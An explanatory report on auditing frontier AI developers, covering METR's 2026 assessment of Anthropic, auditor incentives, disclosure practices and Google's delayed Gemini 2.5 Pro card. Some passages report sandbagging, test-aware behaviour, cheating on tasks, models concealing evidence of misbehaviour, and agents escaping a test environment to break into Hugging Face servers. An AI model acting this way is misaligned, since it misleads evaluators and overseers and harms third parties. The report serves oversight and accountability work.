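A level describes confidence in an audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. Brundage and colleagues consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first examples. METR read redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's draft argument that two Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, along with other internal material.

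At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares the written release procedure with what staff did, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3 the auditor mostly drops that assumption and monitors the company continuously for several years. AAL-4 is meant to detect even a determined attempt to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

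They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both would depend on technology that needs more research, such as records that prove cryptographically how a company used its computers. Their target dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

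### METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because AI that helps build its successors could increase capabilities faster than a company can develop safeguards. Anthropic's policy also treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a threshold.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and received no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. The data covered training methods, computing power, staff numbers, forecasts and the scores of unreleased models. METR called the access unprecedented, as quoted in Mowshowitz's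 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

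The result also depended on which models METR counted. With models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who left out unreleased models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That share is much less certain than the acceleration, because other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

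The assessment also tested a public claim by Anthropic. The company's August risk report said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An evaluator with only the public report could not have compared the two versions.

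That difference matters because it may determine whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a separate article, writing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already.

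The public can check only part of the assessment. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. That may be right, but METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

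The redactions were Anthropic's most visible response to the assessment. METR's preferred wording came after the August report was public, so the first readers did not see it. Anthropic had meanwhile announced new terms for embedded evaluators, with narrower grounds for redaction, but the November report was still covered by an agreement that let the company remove any non-public information.

The assessment falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. It resembles AAL-2 in its eleven-week length and its use of internal data and interviews. But METR examined only one risk at one company, and its published case depends heavily on figures that Anthropic compiled. METR did not aim to examine every safeguard or to confirm that Anthropic had disclosed all its training runs, and the assessment is not a verdict on the company's overall safety.

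### What a certificate covers

Business customers often ask for a certificate, which is quicker to check than an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body inspects these arrangements and returns regularly to confirm that they are still in operation. Under the standard, each company decides how much risk it will accept, so one certified developer could release much more dangerous models than another.

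SOC 2 is an accountant's report on the controls at a service company, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A customer could learn from a SOC 2 report that a developer restricts access to its databases, but not whether the developer's model gives dangerous advice.

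The AIUC-1 standard covers some of what SOC 2 omits. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, developed it for AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks. Certification combines a review of a company's controls with tests of its agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or take actions it should refuse. Brundage and colleagues cite AIUC-1 as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models.

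An AIUC-1 certificate usually covers one product. Suppose a bank buys a certified customer-service agent that runs on a frontier developer's model. The certificate gives the bank evidence about the agent's behaviour in the tests, but not about how the developer trained the underlying model, how well it protects the weights or what more powerful models it uses internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model the company uses.

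Certificates work best for routine questions that many customers share. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier has a working process for handling incidents can save a good deal of effort by asking for a certificate. A buyer worried about a dangerous capability needs the test results, the model version tested and the test conditions.

### When the model changes or detects the test

Unlike a financial audit, which covers a year that has already ended, an AI audit covers systems that the company may change during the audit. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models as of 15 July and was published sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. In the meantime, METR published evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

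Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they no longer apply. Continuous monitoring requires a lasting connection to the company's systems, which few developers have offered outsiders.

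Audit tests become less informative as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. A benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they solve nearly all of it, and harder replacements take longer to build and mark. An auditor may then know that a model has passed the old benchmark's limit, but not by how much.

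A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. It may refuse a harmful request because the prompt looks artificial, then comply in ordinary use. It may also perform worse than it can on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make a risky model look safer. Repeating the same test does not help, because the same cues produce the same behaviour.

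Auditors can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. METR had an AI system review this reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the model was unlikely to be doing so. The review also found many cases of cheating on the tasks. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the results might mislead gave METR more confidence, though a checklist depends on the developer answering fully and truthfully.

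A model's written reasoning can be incomplete, so auditors also need methods that do not rely on it. They can fine-tune the model to perform as well as possible and see whether its scores jump, or look for signs of concealment in its activations. Both methods require the deeper access that Casper and colleagues called for. Auditors can also compare test results with records of real use, which can expose a difference that no single test would show if the records are reliable. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

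## Who chooses, pays and protects the auditor

An auditor may have sound methods and good access and still report what its client wants. In most audit markets, the audited company selects the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the following year. The auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting accurately, and may attract new ones by being known for leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

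### How a company can shape its own audit

A developer can usually influence an audit without asking the auditor for a false statement. Developers share non-public information with outsiders under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, this lets developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. A developer could narrow the scope, delay access, or talk to several auditors and hire the least demanding one. Each decision could have an innocent explanation, such as a fixed launch date or a small budget, so outsiders would find it hard to prove that the developer was steering the result.

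Refusing a fee removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. METR took no payment for its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission for access and will need it again next time. An evaluator whose influence depends on access that nobody else has also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

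Daily contact can also weaken an auditor's independence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies, partly to verify that a promised slowdown was real. Krywko (2026) put the idea to two critics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expected that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would struggle to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

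Both also objected to Anthropic's plan to keep a right to redact reports. The terms Anthropic announced the following month partly met that objection by fixing the categories of redaction in advance. The terms did not address auditors having desks at the company or drinks with its staff, and it is not obvious that they should have. Chiodo himself told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But the conversations that inform an embedded auditor may also make the auditor sympathetic to the company.

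### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

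In practice, the audits were almost useless. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010.

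| | Usual system (240 plants) | Reformed system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year 35,000 to 52,500, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | None that auditors expected | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20 per cent of readings |
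| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over repeat measurements | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, could catch false reports. Staff from engineering colleges went to the same chimney or outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants. Under the usual system, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks put 59 per cent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks.

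The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants where the pool paid them, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, however. In the reformed group, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, against 14 per cent of back-check readings.

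Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was only slightly too high. The size of the average fall also depends on a few control plants with extreme readings. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top one per cent of readings.

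The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some results suggest that two of them, linking pay to accuracy and back-checking auditors' work, may have helped. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate, even at plants where nobody had told them to expect one.

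### What carries over to AI

The failure of the old safeguards is the result that transfers most easily to AI audits. Gujarat had certified auditors, limits on how long they could serve a client, and penalties that were severe on paper. Auditors still wrote false reports, because the plants they audited paid them and nobody repeated their measurements. A certified AI auditor with a three-year contract would face the same incentives.

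The evidence from firms that worked under both systems also applies to AI audits. It suggests that knowing who will hire an audit firm next year is more useful than knowing whether the firm is honest. Without any new law, a developer could reduce its auditor's incentive to please it, for instance by fixing the fee and contract length before work begins and giving up the right to end the contract early over an unwelcome finding.

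Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a second laboratory can establish within days whether the first was wrong. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous without either having been careless. A second team could still repeat part of the work if the developer kept a copy of the exact model version and the first team recorded its prompts and settings. This would catch invented or selectively reported test results, but would do little to check a judgement based on interviews.

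The small number of companies makes random assignment less powerful. Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and 42 audit firms in the first year. The September accord covers six companies, each with its own systems, and few auditors can examine any of them. An auditor may need months to learn how one developer works. Duflo and colleagues thought assignments longer than a year might be preferable in complex settings such as financial auditing.

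The most important difference is that the Gujarat regulator could act on an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had ordered utilities to disconnect about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. No public body can use the accord to do anything similar to an AI developer. Better incentives for auditors could therefore make reports about frontier models more accurate without changing developers' conduct, unless a board, a customer or an insurer acts on them.

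### When the company decides whether it needs an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year to measure whether the tool favours people by race or sex. They must also publish the report and tell applicants that they use the tool. Although the law is binding, employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

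In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as if they were applying for jobs (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each site and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Two employers could run identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and no outsider can check that description. When the researchers contacted employers,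 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The researchers call this "null compliance". A missing report may mean that an employer uses no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it commissioned an audit and hid the result. The public cannot tell which. Because employers decide whether the rule covers their tools, some can avoid an audit, and no one can count how many have broken the rule. The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it was not representative of the city, and the low numbers may not hold for other kinds of work.

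Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a tool is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 80 per cent. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail this test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 80 per cent.

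The law gives employers a reason to withhold a poor audit result. It sets no minimum score, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the tool, but publishing the report could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit could cost much more. AI developers have a similar reason to keep critical audits private, since an audit they publish voluntarily may become evidence against them and they face no fine for withholding it.

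Auditors in New York also work with limited information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the software and what evidence to collect, and that an audit may exclude some historical data if that choice is made public. Most employers rent the software, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect how the vendor built it.

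Enforcement did not make up for these gaps. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city agency handled complaints and reviewed employers. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

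### What the September accord means by "independent"

The accord's signers have even more discretion than New York's employers. The text that Mascellino sets out calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's controls work, but it doesn't describe what makes one independent. New York's law describes an independent auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the employer or the outcome.

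Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could, for example, hire a firm to review controls that it helped design. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, follow defined criteria and submit to outside review of the quality of their work.

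Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and requiring qualifications would probably bring such firms more business. If the signers required accreditation, they might also shut out non-profit evaluators that know more about frontier models but have never sought it. Desai does concede that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system, and she worries that expensive audits would exclude smaller developers.

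The gap exists regardless of who points it out. The accord does not stop a signer from hiring, by 31 December, a consultancy that already earns large fees from advising the company, a non-profit founded by the company's former employees, or an audit firm with no previous connection to the company and no experience of testing AI models. A reader could reasonably distrust the consultancy, want to know more about the non-profit and doubt the audit firm's competence.

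Brundage and colleagues propose more detailed rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor in either direction. Strict waiting periods would currently exclude many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them, because they have recently worked for a developer. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. The institute he founded to promote audits has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage believes these donors want more scrutiny of their employers, and he may be right, but his proposal would require an auditor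 to disclose such donations.

### Protection for researchers and staff

People without a contract with the developer can also find problems in its AI models, but they risk punishment for looking. To test whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer may then close the researcher's account or threaten legal action.

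*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes legal and technical protections for people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The legal protection is a promise by developers not to sue these researchers. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts, since a suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit. Developers could also let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. Some developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves, which gave researchers who hoped for another invitation a reason to soften their criticism.

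Since then developers have mostly expanded programmes that they control. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards to selected researchers who could defeat their models' safeguards, and OpenAI required participants in its biology programme to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such programmes protect their participants and help the company fix faults, but they do not protect an uninvited researcher who wants to publish. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still listed safe harbours as a step for developers and policymakers. The group would protect only those who follow established good practice, and would word the protection so that it leaves no gap in liability for harm.

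Employees who deal with outside auditors can be more exposed than the auditors. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute partly concerns METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident it disclosed in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August.

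Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

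OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was no more specific. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

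The public record does not show who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee could share too much with an auditor while trying to help. A company could also use a broad confidentiality rule to punish an employee for being frank. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rule to know which happened.

The dismissals could affect later audits whichever account is correct. An employee who has read about them may answer an auditor's questions more briefly or refer them to a lawyer, and the auditor will not know what was left out. A company could reduce that risk by stating in the audit agreement what staff may tell the auditor, who decides doubtful cases, and how employees can speak to the auditor in private. Employees could then cite the agreement to defend what they disclosed, and the company would have a clear rule to enforce if someone broke it.

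### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The company does not pay its auditor directly | Part of the package that worked in Gujarat | Someone independent has to run the pool |
| Random assignment | The company cannot shop for a lenient auditor | Part of the same package | Few auditors are qualified, and each needs time to learn the company |
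| Accreditation | Unqualified or dishonest auditors can lose the right to work | Did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | Auditors have no common standard to meet |
| Rotation | No auditor depends on one client for long | A three-year limit did not prevent false reports in Gujarat | The new auditor starts with little knowledge |
| Audits commissioned by insurers | A party that would pay for some failures chooses the auditor | Mostly forecasts | Insurers care about the losses they cover |
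| Tests of public models | The company has no say | METR has tested Chinese models this way | Internal models and records stay out of reach |

The first two remedies depend on each other. Duflo and colleagues reason that back-checks alone would have left auditors with an incentive to please the plants that rehired them. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept a higher fee without doing better work, and random assignment would have achieved little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. A developer that adopts only one of these measures and advertises its audits as independent has probably not solved the problem.

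A pool would probably not be hard to fund. Brundage and colleagues put the price of an AAL-2 audit at roughly $1 million or more, so six would cost upwards of $6 million, which is little for companies of this size. Deciding who controls the pool is harder. If the companies run it together, they can still replace an auditor that all of them dislike. An outside panel funded several years in advance would be better protected. With so few candidates, the panel would not need to draw lots. It could choose the auditor itself, as long as the company could veto the choice only for a proven conflict of interest.

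Accreditation would be worth more if someone inspected the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Congress created the accounting board in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted mandatory rotation of auditors, but this did not become law.

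Rotating audit organisations may not suit frontier AI while so much of an auditor's value comes from knowing the company. A developer could instead keep the same organisation for several years and rotate the individuals who work in the developer's offices. That would preserve the records and some of the expertise, and it would partly answer Chiodo's worry about friendships. But few evaluators could supply two teams if, as Chiodo thinks, each team needs an expert to match every role in the development team.

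Insurers have more reason than developers to want a strict audit, since a lenient one could leave them with a claim to pay. But an insurer loses no more than the policy limit, however large the harm, and nothing from risks it has excluded. An insurer competing for customers may also accept a lenient audit to win one. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance, developed the AIUC-1 standard and helps fund Brundage's institute, and some of its staff co-wrote the Brundage proposal.

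Testing public models avoids the conflict over access. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the companies' involvement, and an outsider could also examine a public model that a developer had left out of its own audit.

An outsider who tests as an ordinary customer may also see more typical behaviour. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that frontier models change their answers depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, Krywko reports, but a model might treat an auditor working on a developer's laptop as one of those employees.

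Whoever runs a public test chooses what to test and may do business with the companies concerned, so readers should ask about both. Public tests also cannot cover models that a company uses only internally, or show whether staff reported a warning or a manager ignored it. But they can make a hired auditor's report easier to challenge. If an auditor finds that a product's agents rarely cheat on their tasks and an outside test shows that they often do, the auditor will have to explain the difference.

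## What developers disclose about training and deployment

The public depends mostly on companies' own written accounts for facts that outside tests cannot reveal, such as how a company trained a model and which risks it found before launch.

| Document | Usual contents | Common omissions |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A model's abilities and limits, safety tests and safeguards | The test questions and code; the model's size and design; the names of outside testers |
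| Safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a company tests for, its risk thresholds and its planned response | Results for any particular model |
| Training-data summary | Broad types of source, such as web pages, licensed works and user data | The names of licensed sources; the amount of data; the mix of languages |
| Usage report | The kinds of task people give the model | Total use; the largest customers |
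| Incident report | What went wrong and how the company responded | Near misses; incidents that nobody noticed |

Some companies call their system cards model cards, as in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their main models, in cards and elsewhere. Twelve had published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, disclosed too little about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, to earn any points in that category.

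A safety framework covers models the company has not yet built, so readers need the framework to learn where the risk thresholds are and the system card to learn whether a model has reached one. Seven of the 13 companies had published risk thresholds. Even when a company publishes thresholds, an outsider may disagree with it about whether a model has reached one, as METR did with Anthropic in 2026.

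Companies reveal much less about training data. Eight of the 13 gave no usable information on its size, languages or subject matter, and offered no access to it or instructions for recreating it. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Developers that let anyone download their models can disclose just as little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Full disclosure is possible, though. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code. The European Union now requires a public summary of training data. Users usually have to consult a privacy policy to learn whether a company trains on their conversations.

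Anthropic has led on usage reports, with a study of one million consumer conversations and another of the work people do with Claude. Most companies do not publish total use, which limits the value of their other disclosures. For example, readers cannot calculate yearly energy use from the energy per query without knowing the number of queries. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, say they lack some usage information because their customers hold it.

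Incident reports depend on someone noticing a failure and deciding to tell others. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, a record. The total can rise because systems fail more often, more people use them or more people report failures. A developer that reports every incident may look more dangerous than one that reports none.

### What a reader needs in order to act

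Disclosure changes a developer's conduct only if somebody reads the document, compares it with a competitor's or with an earlier promise, and can respond. A bank might buy the model with better evidence that it doesn't leak data. A journalist might ask why a test is missing, and an investor might ask the board the same question. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect public scores to create this kind of pressure. They also think specific targets help employees who want more openness to argue for it inside the company.

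Developers' disclosures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own format. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes a standard format. Its sample report combines entries from nine developers but fills in only 82 of 100 items. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' documents into a set of trading cards so that people can compare safety evidence and spot gaps.

Some disclosures are too vague to be useful. Wan and colleagues give the example of describing a language model's capabilities as "text generation", which is true of every language model. Other disclosures are selective. Companies unsurprisingly publish more about capabilities than about risks, since good capability scores help sell a product and published risks might help someone sue the company.

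Outsiders also cannot verify many of the developers' statements. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. Three companies reported how well their safeguards worked, but none let outsiders reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may score well on questions because they appeared in that data.

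Even clear and complete documentation can be published too late. Customers may have already built the model into their products before they can read about a risk that could have changed their choice.

### The delayed card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

By 2025 Google had promised in three separate pledges to report publicly on its models. It joined the White House commitments in 2023, then in October of that year accepted a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. The code calls for public reports on a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. In 2024 Google joined the Seoul commitments and also agreed there to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks of its models.

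Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote that the White House reporting promise almost certainly covered the model. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

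The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a different reason for the missing card. The release was "experimental", she said, and Google would publish a card when the model reached full production. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". He said Google might not have finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or might have begun to withhold results until a model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini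 2.5 Pro*). Google said any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It now mentioned external testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

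After the objections in the press, a member of the British parliament asked the government in July whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, replying for the technology department, said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

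On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They called on Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers and the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that the testers had included the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had also given the model to the AI Security Institute, but only after the public release.

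PauseAI's letter *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* calls the release a dangerous precedent. In a background document, PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks when it published its report late, and explicitly broke its promise to explain the role of governments when it didn't answer reporters who asked. The first complaint is weaker because the pledges set no deadline for a report, so Google can claim that a late one still counts. Google might reply to the second that it had promised a general explanation, not a list of testers for each model.

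Google also gained time by calling its release "experimental". If a duty to report begins at deployment and the company defines deployment, the company decides when the duty begins. That April, OpenAI similarly avoided a safety report for GPT-4.1 by saying that it was "not a frontier model". Yet OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety tests. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool 22 days late. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had still not released a safety report for it by the end of August.

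There is no evidence that Google's delay hurt anyone, but for 34 days outsiders had little more than the company's assurance to go on. As Transformer argued at the time, without a model card they could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests or whether the model was safe to release.

It is unclear whether criticism led Google to publish the model card sooner, since Google had promised one before most of the criticism appeared. There is better evidence that criticism led Google to disclose the testers' names. Google left them out of its reports from April to June and gave them to TIME only when the letter was about to appear. Getting the names took persistent reporters, a campaign group and 60 politicians, and most model cards will not receive that much attention.

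### How the Transparency Index scores companies

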